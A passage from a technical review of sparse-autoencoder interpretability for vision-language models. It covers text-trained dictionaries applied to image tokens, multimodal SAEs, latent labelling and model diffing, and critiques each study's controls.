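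A shared decoder doesn't ensure that each latent serves all models, either. The random projections leave the models' directions for a concept almost perpendicular. A single direction standing in for three perpendicular ones keeps only a third of their squared length on average. The R² of 0.54 is higher than that, so the shared dictionary seems to also contain many directions that serve mainly one model, much as a dictionary for CLIP can hold separate latents for images and text.

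The retrieval results support this reading. Zhu and Luo tested four models on about 5,000 images, using an image's shared reconstruction from one model to search for the same image among the reconstructions from another. The right image came first in 3% of searches. That is about 150 times better than chance, so some latents carry over, but the models are far from having a common representation. In another test, a linear layer trained to match images across models found the right image 96% of the time, even without an SAE. The models evidently contain much of the same information, and a suitable linear map makes most of it comparable.

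Zhu and Luo also applied the finished dictionary to CLIP, which it had not been trained on. They froze the encoder and the shared decoder, then trained a new linear input layer and a private decoder. The shared part reached an R² of about 0.5, and the whole SAE reached 0.83, higher than for any of the original models. This may be because the new input layer could learn to map CLIP's features to where the frozen dictionary works best, while the original models had to use random projections. Repeating the test with a frozen dictionary of random directions would show how much of the result depends on the concepts GB-SAE learned.

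## Applying text-trained dictionaries to image tokens

Almost all the dictionaries described so far were trained on the same kind of activations they were used to describe. In assistants such as LLaVA, image tokens pass through the same layers as words, so researchers can also try a dictionary trained on text on image tokens. For several language models, they have already trained SAEs on text and labelled the latents. If such an SAE also works on image tokens, the language model probably represents pictures with some of the features it uses for text. *Line of Sight* (2025) mentions an early example from Anthropic's model Claude, in which an SAE trained only on text had a multimodal latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

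### Three measures and what failure on each would mean

The test feeds the image tokens at each layer to that layer's text-trained SAE and measures the reconstruction error, the number of active latents (L0), and whether the descriptions of the active latents match the image.

A high reconstruction error means that the image tokens contain something the SAE cannot rebuild from text features. A high L0 means that the SAE cannot represent the tokens with a few latents and instead activates many of them weakly. If the latents' labels don't fit the image tokens they fire on, either the latents are firing for some other reason or the labels are too narrow.

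A text-trained SAE can represent an image token with few, correctly described latents and still reconstruct it poorly. Suppose an image token is 3u + 4v, where u is the text direction for "dog", v is a direction that text rarely uses, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. The dog latent has an activation of 3 and no other latent activates. L0 is 1 and the description "dog" is correct, but the SAE returns only 3u, so it misses 16 of the token's 25 units of squared length.

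If the same token were ten times as long, a latent whose encoder direction overlaps with v by 0.1 would score 4 instead of 0.4, and would fire instead of staying off. A large dictionary can have many such latents. If the SAE still missed the v part, the squared error would rise from 16 to 1,600. Both the error and L0 would look much worse, even though the token's direction had not changed.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured nine combinations of image encoder and language model and found that image token vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors. Vector length also differs between language models. According to Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, the average word vector entering Gemma-2-2B has a length of 80.7, compared with 1.03 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Raw reconstruction errors are therefore not comparable across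 models, and even within one model they partly measure vector length.

### A frozen Gemma with a linear adapter

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran the most controlled version of this test. They connected CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder to Google's language model Gemma-2-2B through a single linear layer, the adapter. They froze both models and trained only the adapter, so the language model could not develop new features for images, and the adapter had to produce vectors that the language model's existing weights could use.

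They trained the adapter in two stages, as for LLaVA, but with 665,000 examples of instructions and answers in the second. The resulting assistant worked but was weak. On POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, it reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the original LLaVA and 87% for LLaVA-1.5. On GQA, a test of questions about objects and their relations, it scored 39.6% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 62%.

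The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection with dictionaries for every layer. For each layer, the group used 5,000 examples to compute the average squared error over the image tokens and the density, which is L0 divided by the number of latents.

For the descriptions, they used 1,000 examples. They first removed latents that were active on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text the descriptions were based on. From the remaining latents, they took the three with the strongest activations anywhere in the image. GPT-4o then judged whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

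In the early layers, the image tokens had high error and density, and the descriptions rarely fitted. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual representations are fully mapped onto language features by then, and that the image encoder's output is fundamentally mismatched with the early layers.

The words of the question can't explain why the matching latents activate on the image tokens. The image tokens come before the question in the input, and a token in Gemma can only receive information from earlier positions.

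Length is harder to rule out, because the error is not normalised. Text vectors usually grow from layer to layer as each layer adds to the residual stream, so SAEs for late layers are trained on longer vectors. If image tokens start out much longer than text vectors, their length would be closer to what the late SAEs were trained on, even if their direction stayed the same. Scaling each image token to the typical length of text at its layer, and reporting the share of variance explained, would show how much of the convergence remains.

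### How lenient is the description test?

The judge needs only one good match among three latents, so success by chance is fairly likely. If a random description fits a random picture 10% of the time, at least one of three independent descriptions will fit 27% of the time. If the rate is 20%, at least one will fit 49% of the time. Many descriptions of latents are broad, such as "references to buildings and structures", and most photographs contain something that fits a broad description. The best control would be to show the judge each set of descriptions with the wrong picture, but Venhoff and colleagues do not report one.

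The rule also gives little information about the typical image token. Each picture has 256 tokens, and the three latents are the strongest across all of them. A picture counts as a success if one token activates one fitting latent, whatever the other 255 do, so "fully mapped" is too strong a conclusion from this measure.

In other ways, the test is strict. A latent for people would probably be active on more than 5% of the images, so the filter would remove it even when the image is a portrait. The filter may also lower the match rate in early layers. If the image tokens there activate much of the dictionary, many latents will exceed the 5% limit, including some that carry information about the picture. The judge receives only the strongest of the remaining latents.

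The text-only baseline helps with some of these problems. For each example, the group wrote a passage containing the words "Consider the following information:", the correct answer and the question, then ran it through Gemma without the image. The passage should activate latents for much of the same content as the image. If the descriptions of those latents also failed to match at layer 2, we would blame the labels or the judge, not the image tokens. The baseline also helps account for a difference between models. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, while the assistant uses the instruction-tuned version, and any loss from that difference would affect the text passages as well.

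But the baseline shows roughly the best result the test can give, not the result expected by chance. It is an imperfect upper limit because a one-word answer describes much less than the picture, so the image tokens have more ways to produce a match.

### Is the visual content missing from the early layers?

The language model receives the picture only through the image tokens at its input, so any information its later layers have about the picture must already be in those tokens in some form. Neo and colleagues' experiment on LLaVA-1.5 supports this, since overwriting an object's input tokens usually made the model stop naming it. The early mismatch must therefore arise because the text dictionary does not cover the form this information takes.

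Krojer and colleagues found a way to interpret much of what image tokens represent. They ran about three million short descriptions of image regions through a language model and stored each word's vector at eight layers. For each image token, they then looked up the stored vectors, from any layer, with the highest cosine similarity to it. A token in a picture of a clock tower might be closest to the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words related to the token's image patch or to something else in the picture.

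By this measure, 60% to 85% of image tokens were readable at almost every layer, including the input, in nearly all nine combinations. Comparing image tokens with the model's plain word vectors, as earlier work did, gave much lower rates for most models. The closest matches for image tokens at the input mostly came from middle layers, around 8 to 16.

That could explain the results with SAEs. The layer 1 SAE was trained only on text vectors from layer 1, which still represent individual words more than their meaning in context. If image tokens enter the model already resembling text from layer 8 or 16, they will be closer to the training data of the later SAEs than to that of the early ones. Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens change very little across layers, so the convergence may come largely from text vectors becoming more like image vectors. Applying a middle-layer SAE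 to image tokens at the input could test this.

This judge is also lenient, since one related word out of five is enough for it to accept a token. The start of training provides a rough control. After only 100 of the 12,000 steps, when the connector between the two models had learned very little, the judge accepted about 12% of the tokens. But when a connector was trained only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, about 38% of its tokens still counted as readable, mostly because of generic words such as "upper" and "background".

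An SAE can reconstruct an image token poorly even when the token's nearest text vector is readable. For CLIP with LLaMA-3 or Qwen2, the highest similarities between image tokens and text vectors at layer 16 clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4. At a similarity of 0.4, the closest text vector accounts for only 16% of the image token's squared length. In the earlier example, the SAE missed most of the dog token even though the token's similarity with the dog direction was higher, at 0.6.

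Speech experiments give further evidence that a frozen language model can use vectors that text doesn't cover. Kielian and colleagues trained a single linear layer to connect a speech encoder to Gemma-3-4B and got a word error rate of 2.98% on clean recordings. They then tried to use linear maps to transfer speech vectors made for one language model to another. With a map fitted on the speech vectors themselves, the best pair of models reached 3.22%. With maps fitted only on vocabulary or text, none of the 628,167 transcriptions had an error rate below 50%. The speech vectors evidently depend on directions that text alone does not determine, though this may not be true of images.

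### Training the projector under an SAE constraint

Kravets, Li and colleagues repeated the test on more models in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (May 2026), then tried to remove the mismatch. They used Venhoff and colleagues' training setup with three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden image regions) and three frozen language models.

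Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern. Reconstruction error and density for image tokens were high in the early layers and approached the values for text only in the last ones. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, both stayed high through the whole network, and few descriptions fitted at any layer, so late convergence is not a general property of language models.

The text SAE's failure on LLaMA may not be due to LLaMA itself. The unconstrained LLaMA assistants scored about 41% on GQA, slightly worse than those built on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that the projector (the linear layer from encoder to language model) was poorly trained. The length of the image token vectors could also play a role. In Krojer and colleagues' experiments, these vectors were extremely long for LLaMA-3-8B, and the longest appeared at the input. By their method, which ignores length, 62% of LLaMA's image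 tokens were readable with SigLIP as the encoder and 77% with DINOv2. The two groups trained different connectors, but the comparison suggests that a text SAE can fail on LLaMA even when the content is readable.

To bring the image tokens closer to text, Kravets and colleagues add the SAE's error to the projector's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\|\text{SAE}_l(e_l)-e_l\|_2^2$$

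Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the words of the answer, $e_l$ is an image token at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of constrained layers. The SAEs and both models stay frozen. The projector is trained to produce vectors that the language model can use to answer questions and that the text SAEs can reconstruct.

With this constraint, error and density matched those of text from the first layer on, for both LLaMA and Gemma. The training loss optimizes for this, so the result is modest. The projector can also lower the raw squared error by producing shorter vectors. On 500 pictures unlike the training photographs, such as clipart, sketches and paintings, the error was 6.49 for image tokens and 6.92 for text, with densities of 0.42% and 0.48%. The image tokens were thus slightly easier to reconstruct than real text, which might mean that they had become simpler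 as well as more like words.

The descriptions are better evidence because the loss never uses them. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, the constraint tripled the average match rate. Kravets and colleagues report a rate of 63% on ordinary images and 58% on the clipart and sketches. LLaMA reached similar rates to Gemma. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the matches under the same rule, which requires only one of three latents to match, so the rates again include chance matches. But a lenient rule would help both kinds of projector, so it can't easily explain a threefold difference.

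For latents whose description named an object in the image, Kravets and colleagues also checked whether the token with the strongest activation lay inside the object's bounding box. With Gemma-2-2B, it did in 93% of cases for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and only 20% for CLIP. With Gemma-2-9B, CLIP reached 64%. A description that fits the image therefore often doesn't fit the patch where the latent is most active in CLIP. They attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image. CLIP's outlier tokens, which carry information about the whole image, could also contribute.

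The effect on the assistant's performance depended on the models:

| Language model | Image encoder | GQA, unconstrained | GQA, constrained | POPE, unconstrained | POPE, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0% | 41.0% | 81.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.5% | 42.1% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6% | 44.2% | 83.1% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.4% | 47.3% | 83.8% | 83.2% |
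| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3% | 44.5% | 76.3% | 79.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.0% | 51.6% | 76.6% | 84.2% |

The constraint lowered Gemma's scores slightly with DINOv2 and by up to 7 percentage points with CLIP, while LLaMA's scores improved with every encoder. The small differences may not mean much, because CLIP with an unconstrained Gemma-2-2B scored 81.6% on POPE here and 72.6% in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, although the setup was nominally the same. If separate runs can differ by 9 points, only LLaMA's large gain on GQA with DINOv2 stands out clearly. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint acts as a helpful regulariser for LLaMA, which would fit with the unconstrained projector having trained badly.

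These results come from constraining the first five layers. Constraining more layers raised the match rate up to a point, but constraining all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B lowered it again, especially in the last layers. Of the settings the group tried, constraining the first five layers kept performance closest to that of the unconstrained assistant.

The experiment shows that a linear projector can express much of a picture in a form the text dictionary covers. It doesn't show that ordinary assistants do this, because the constraint changes the image tokens that the SAE describes. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the original test by training a new sparse encoder shared by image and text features, instead of reusing one trained only on text.

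### When the language model has changed too

When the language model is frozen, it processes plain text exactly as it did before, so any extra failure of a text-trained SAE on image tokens must come from the tokens themselves. Most vision-language assistants are harder to test because their language model is also trained on images, which can add new directions for visual content and may shift its old features. The SAE can then fail on image tokens because they are new to it, because the model has changed, or both.

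The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on SAE transfer varies by model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs trained on a base language model mostly work on the chat version too. Gemma 1 2B was an exception, and the SAEs were also bad at reconstructing the small share of activations with unusually large norms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found a large drop in performance for Gemma-2B and a much smaller one for Mistral-7B.

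An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its feature labels no longer apply. *Feature Drift* (2026) found that base SAEs reconstructed base and chat models about equally well, but individual latents changed what they responded to. Some began to activate on harmful instructions in the chat model. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses dictionaries to look for features that visual training has changed in this way.

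Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tried the harder test on an assistant built from Gemma 1 2B, the model on which transfer had worked poorly. They ran images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, through the assistant. After removing latents that fired on more than 1,000 images, they checked which of the remaining latents in the base model's text SAEs were active.

The latents' descriptions fit the images better at deeper layers, as they did in the frozen Gemma. At layer 0, the most common latent for dolphins was described as "technical information related to cooking recipes and server deployment" and appeared for 30 of 100 dolphin pictures. At layer 10, the most common latent was for underwater animals and marine research, and it appeared for 88. For skyscrapers, the top description changed from real estate listings at layer 0 to buildings and structures at layer 12.

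One of the odd matches was a layer 12 latent labeled "terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure", which was active for 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. Perhaps the latent represents the word "cloud" in all its senses, and its label is too narrow because it was written from text examples. A judge who saw only the label would probably call this a mismatch.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on the latents. The best classifier came close to the F1 score of the assistant's own image encoder, which was 0.85. Layer 10 worked best, but layer 6 did moderately well if the classifier could use many latents. One of the top latents for dolphins at layer 6 was described as the title of a book about long-lived communities, so the latents evidently carry information about the picture even at layers where their text labels don't yet fit it.

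### SAE-V and models trained on images from the start

*SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared text-only dictionaries with multimodal ones. They trained one SAE on plain text and another, which they call SAE-V, on web documents that mix text with images. They did this for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose language model is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, and for Chameleon-7B.

Chameleon is an even harder case than a fine-tuned assistant. It converts images into discrete tokens, without a separate image encoder like CLIP, and learns from images and text together. Because images were not added to an already trained text-only model, Chameleon need not represent a picture of a dog with the features it uses for the word "dog". Lou and colleagues also tested Anole-7B, a variant of Chameleon that can generate images.

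| Model | L0, text-only dictionary | L0, multimodal dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

On Chameleon, the text-only SAE activated almost 25,000 latents per token to describe a vector with 4,096 coordinates. Lou and colleagues report that only about 30,000 latents were ever active in training, so most of the usable latents fired on each token. They attribute this to image tokens that the SAE had not seen before. But that explanation should also apply to Anole, where L0 was a normal 62. The difference between two closely related models suggests that something specific to the Chameleon SAE also went wrong.

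Anole shows why L0, the number of active features per token, isn't enough to judge an SAE. The reconstruction measure compared each SAE with two references, the original activations and activations set to zero. The text-only dictionary did worse than the zeros on both Chameleon and Anole, even though its L0 on Anole was suitably low. The multimodal dictionary did better than the text-only one on all three models.

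For LLaVA-NeXT, the text-only dictionary did not fail in this way, although the multimodal one still reconstructed better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the multimodal dictionary had about twice as many active latents (L0). Lou and colleagues attribute the higher L0 to the extra image tokens. Training both dictionaries to the same L0 would separate the benefit of training on images from the benefit of having more active latents.

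They then tested transfer between LLaVA-NeXT and its base model, Mistral-7B. A text-only SAE trained on Mistral and one trained on LLaVA-NeXT had almost the same reconstruction loss on every task, with and without images. Visual training therefore seems to have changed Mistral's representation of text very little, at least at layer 16, the only layer they used. Changed weights are thus unlikely to explain why the text dictionary did worse on LLaVA-NeXT. More likely, the main reason is that it was not trained on image tokens.

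Layer 16 is also halfway through Mistral's 32 layers. In the frozen Gemma, image tokens converged with text about 70% of the way through, which would be around layer 22 in Mistral. A text-only dictionary might do better on LLaVA-NeXT at that depth.

The multimodal dictionary also worked on the base language model, where its loss was about half that of the text-only dictionary. This is surprising because the base model has never processed images, and the multimodal dictionary's higher L0 may again be part of the reason. But the result gives no sign that including images made the dictionary worse at describing text.

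## Dictionaries trained on images and text inside an assistant

A dictionary trained only on text can have latents that respond to images, as Anthropic found for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it misses much of what image tokens contain. To capture more, researchers can train on both images and text with almost the same procedure. They run the assistant on images with captions or questions, collect the vectors at one layer, and train a single SAE on all of them. An ordinary SAE receives no labels showing which vectors came from images, so whether a latent responds to images, text or both depends on what lowers the loss.

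### Why image tokens can dominate the dictionary

An image takes up 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, while a caption might have 64, so 90% of the training vectors come from image tokens. Suppose one latent would remove one unit of squared error per token on 5% of the image tokens, and another would do the same on 5% of the text tokens. The image latent would save 28.8 units per captioned image and the text latent 3.2, so training favours the image latent if the dictionary has room for only one. The imbalance can be larger in LLaVA-NeXT, which also receives enlarged sections of the image, each with its own tokens.

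Image token vectors can also be much longer than text vectors, which gives errors on them even more weight in the loss.

One remedy is to sample equal numbers of image and text tokens. Another is to average the error separately for each modality and give the two averages equal weight. In the example, both latents would then lower the loss by 0.025. Correcting for vector length requires rescaling the vectors, which neither method does.

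### Labels written by a larger model

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained the first large dictionary of this kind. Their SAE takes vectors from layer 25 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B. It has 131,072 latents (an expansion factor of 32) and uses TopK with k = 256. They trained it on the roughly 779,000 examples used to fine-tune the assistant, in the same format. Doubling the number of latents did not lower the loss.

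Since nobody can label that many latents by hand, the group had a larger assistant, LLaVA-OV-72B, do it:

1. Run 46,684 images through the model and average each latent's activation over the 576 patches of each image.
2. Take the five images with the highest averages.
3. Black out all patches except those that most activate the latent.
4. Ask the larger assistant what the visible parts have in common. It may answer that it cannot find anything.

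To check the labels, they shortened each one to a few words and had a segmentation model outline the matching objects in the same images. They then measured the overlap between the outlined area and the latent's active patches, as the shared area divided by the total area covered by either (intersection over union, or IoU). They also used CLIP to score how well each label matched the latent's images. These are the results for 5,000 latents:

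| Type of label | Overlap (IoU) | CLIP score, top images | CLIP score, random images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 | 18.2 |

The overlap of 0.005 for random images is a weak baseline because most random images don't show the labeled thing, which almost guarantees an overlap near zero. A stricter control would keep the five top images and swap in another latent's label. An overlap of 0.20 is still low, because two regions of equal size with this IoU share only a third of their area. Some of the mismatch is harmless, for example if a latent fires on the wheels and its label is "car". The colour labels look poor on both measures.

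GPT-4o judged 89% of 600 labels to be consistent with the active regions, while human experts accepted 75% of a sample of 60. Because the sample was small, the human figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Labels that are right roughly three quarters of the time are useful for searching a dictionary, but too unreliable to trust individually.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found that splitting the task of describing latents into two steps produced usable descriptions for more of them. When they asked a model to compare several masked images directly, it produced a usable description for 66.4% of the latents in one layer. When one model first described each image and another summarised the descriptions, the rate was 98.8%. For a latent that responded to Big Ben, the direct method found no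 common visual characteristic, while the two-step method produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". However, the 98.8% counts every latent that received a description, whether or not the description was correct.

### How people rated latents and neurons in LLaVA-NeXT

*Line of Sight*, by Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, compared SAE latents with neurons, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. Rajaram and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Vicuna. They trained ReLU SAEs on layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, with balanced numbers of image and text tokens from 1.2 million captioned images. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, with an average of 5 active per token, compared with the 256 that Zhang and colleagues allowed.

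Balancing the tokens did not make the SAEs equally reliable for both modalities. Accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell only slightly when the group replaced the image tokens with their reconstructions, but dropped almost to chance when they replaced all tokens. They suspect that the training data, mostly captions, differed too much from multiple-choice questions.

For the ratings, the group sampled 25 latents and 50 neurons, apparently from each of the five layers, though this doesn't fit their stated total of 250 units. Expert raters saw examples from across each unit's range of activation, with images and text shown separately. They described what the unit responded to in images and in text, or marked it as uninterpretable. A unit counted as multimodal if the raters decided that its two descriptions matched.

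Latents were only slightly more interpretable than neurons, and both were highly interpretable at every layer. A much larger share of neurons than of latents responded only to text.

The sample is small. If about 80% of both kinds of unit were interpretable, the difference in that rate between 25 latents and 50 neurons would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. With all five layers combined, it would be about 9 points. So the ratings rule out a huge advantage for latents but don't show whether there is a modest one.

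Another test in the same paper favours the latents. The researchers took the difference between the average image-token vectors of two ImageNet classes, then looked for a few dictionary directions that add up to it. Fewer than 100 latents gave a good approximation, while neurons formed a worse dictionary. The SAE may have an advantage over neurons here because a larger dictionary makes any vector easier to approximate. But dictionary size can't explain why the latents could approximate class differences much more easily than random vectors. The latents are therefore suited to describing ImageNet classes, even if people find single neurons almost as easy to interpret.

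The dictionary was less useful for adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to alter the model's answer. These changes affected hundreds of latents, and the most affected ones had no obvious connection to the new answer.

### Why the advantage is smaller than in CLIP

Pach and colleagues reported MonoSemanticity scores of up to 0.86 for latents in CLIP SAEs as wide as the layer, against 0.01 for the best neuron. The LLaVA-NeXT results seem to contradict this, but the two comparisons differ in several ways.

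The measure probably matters most, because MonoSemanticity gives low scores to neurons that are slightly active on nearly everything, regardless of what their strongest examples show. Pach and colleagues' user study suggested only about a two-to-one preference for latents over neurons.

The raters also answered different questions. In the CLIP study, they chose the more coherent of two units, so a small difference was enough to decide. In the LLaVA-NeXT study, they judged each unit separately. If they could describe 80% of the neurons, the latents could score at most 20 percentage points higher, however much cleaner they were.

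The models may contribute too. Pach and colleagues used CLS tokens and final embeddings, which summarise a whole picture and therefore have to combine many concepts, while an image token in LLaVA-NeXT mainly describes one patch. It also matters which neurons the raters saw, and *Line of Sight* doesn't specify whether "neurons" means the units inside an MLP or the coordinates of the residual stream. We would expect the MLP units to be cleaner because they have a privileged basis.

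Finally, the SAEs differed in sparsity, and one with 5 active latents per token may have to combine concepts that a less sparse one could separate. Rating CLIP and LLaVA-NeXT units with the same questions, the same number of examples and SAEs of similar sparsity would show which of these differences matters. For now, the large advantage in CLIP is not a good guide to how much an SAE will help in an assistant.

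### Do more latents become bimodal with depth?

In *Line of Sight*, raters judged more units to be multimodal in later layers than in earlier ones. The trend held for neurons as well as SAE latents, so the SAE can't have created it. This also fits the findings from the frozen Gemma, where image tokens only began to resemble text about two thirds of the way through the model.

LLaVA-NeXT may depend less on image tokens in its later layers. When the group set all image tokens to zero at a layer after layer 12, the model's descriptions remained coherent. They took this as evidence that the information had already moved to the text tokens. However, the test measured whether the descriptions were well formed, so a fluent description of the wrong picture would also pass. If the conclusion is right, many of the bimodal latents in deep layers describe image tokens that the model no longer needs.

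Olson and colleagues used an SAE on the middle layers of LLaVA 1.5 to look for latents shared between text and images. They asked the model to define a concept without an image ("What is a clock?") and recorded the most active 1% of latents. Then they showed it a picture from the same class, asked for a description without naming the class, and recorded the latents again. For nearly all the classes they examined, the two sets overlapped.

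This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the second set of latents came from the words of LLaVA's response and not from the image tokens. If the response mentions a clock, the comparison is between two texts about clocks. Both texts are explanatory answers, so they may also share latents that have nothing to do with clocks. Comparing the definition of a clock with the description of a horse would show how much overlap to expect when the subjects differ. Olson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

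SAEs were also trained on the projector's output and on layer 6 of the language model. The patches active at the projector mostly stayed active at layer 6, where more patches also became active. The image's layout thus seems to survive the first few layers.

### Groups of related latents

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents may have separate ones for trucks and jeeps but nothing that connects them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, train a second SAE to find such connections. Its inputs are the decoder directions of the first SAE, not the assistant's activations. If $w_j$ is the direction of latent j and $\hat w_j$ its reconstruction by the second SAE, the total loss is, apart from sparsity terms,

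$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|w_j-\hat w_j\|_2^2$$

The first SAE has 20,000 latents with 6 active per input, and the second has 10,000 with 2 active. Each latent in the first SAE belongs to the latent in the second that its direction activates most. In one example, the latents for trucks and jeeps both belong to a latent for vehicles.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the more obvious design of feeding the first SAE's activations into the second can't reconstruct all its inputs well. There are about 9 × 10²² ways to choose 6 active latents out of 20,000 in the first SAE, but only 50 million ways to choose 2 out of 10,000 in the second. Many of the first SAE's combinations would therefore have to share the same active latents in the second and differ only slightly in activation.

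To measure whether a group is coherent, they first compute the average embedding of the images that activate each latent, weighted by activation. The score of a group is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of its latents. They compared SAE++ with eight other designs. Most of these have no built-in groups, so the researchers formed groups from latents that are often active together. Because this could put the other designs at a disadvantage, they also ran a control that grouped every dictionary with the same clustering method:

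| Model | Images | SAE++ | Best other design | SAE++, same clustering | Best other, same clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.75 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | COCO | 0.94 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | COCO | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-4B | COCO | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

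Only the LLaVA activations come from the language model (layer 39). The Qwen and Gemma activations come from the image encoder, so those results provide little evidence about features shared with text.

The score has a serious weakness, roughly the opposite of MonoSemanticity's. If two latents are equally active on every image, both have the dataset's average embedding, so their similarity is 1 even though neither represents anything. Two copies of the same latent also score 1. For Qwen on ImageNet, the median group scored 0.9999. Latents for trucks and jeeps should differ by more than that, so many groups probably consist of near-copies or of latents that fire on very similar sets of images. Training the two SAEs together may make this more likely, because the second term of the loss is lower when the directions in a group are alike. When Zhao and colleagues stopped that term from changing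 the first SAE's directions, the average score fell from 0.78 to 0.63.

Their steering experiment on Qwen doesn't depend on this score. When they activated a whole group, judges found the target concept in 71% of the descriptions, compared with 60% for the group's best single latent, 41% for groups from a Matryoshka SAE and 11% without steering. But changing a whole group may alter the activations more than changing one latent does, which could account for part of the difference between 71% and 60%.

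### Training on only the image tokens or only the text tokens

Most of these SAEs start from random weights. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) instead start from existing dictionaries for text and continue training them on an assistant's activations. Each latent keeps its index, so one can check how far its direction has moved. The method, MMDiff, is meant to show which features an assistant inherited from its language model and which ones visual training changed.

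One study used 50,000 pairs of images and questions and three assistants: LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. For each assistant, it trained one SAE on all tokens, one on only the image tokens and one on only the text tokens. It also trained a control SAE on all tokens, starting from random weights. The text-only SAE had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original dictionary. The latents' directions changed more in the all-token and image-only SAEs, especially in the early layers.

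We would expect this if image tokens in early layers lie outside the space that the text dictionary covers. But an SAE that starts from a text dictionary has less to learn when it only has to reconstruct text, so this doesn't mean that text tokens are generally better training data.

Batra and colleagues chose the text-only version for their analysis. It can still find visual features because text tokens receive information from the image through attention. For instance, the vector for the word "left" in a question can contain information about what is on the left of the picture. This SAE may miss visual detail that never reaches the text tokens.

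A latent counts as adapted if its direction is among the 25% that changed most and it is active at all on visual inputs. About 5% of latents met both conditions in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5. Because 25% of latents always meet the first condition, these figures measure how many of the most-changed latents respond to visual input, not how much visual training changed each model. About four fifths of them do in PaliGemma 2 but only one fifth in LLaVA-MORE, where most of the largest changes therefore seem to have other causes, such as a different style of text.

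To find latents for a particular task, the group compared how often each one fired on task questions, such as those about spatial relations, and on ordinary questions. They then replaced the questions with neutral ones, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", and discarded latents that stopped firing. About 60% of the spatial candidates passed this check. In the end, 711 of about a million latents remained for LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 of 416,000 for PaliGemma 2.

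Removing the direction of one top spatial latent at a time from the text tokens at every layer lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the assistant, and changed accuracy on general questions by at most 1.5 points. The spatial questions for each latent came from the examples that activated it most, so the drop would be smaller on spatial questions in general.

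### Keeping a latent within one region

The structured SAE of Liao and colleagues adds information that token-by-token training ignores, namely which patches belong together. In an ordinary SAE for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a latent for a park bench might also fire on patches of grass. To prevent this, they first divide each image into regions of patches that are close together and attend to each other. Let $s_j^g$ be the square root of the number of patches in region g on which latent j is active. Training then adds two penalties, each with its own weight:

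$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}s_j^g\Big)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j^g$$

where N is the number of latents and G the number of regions.

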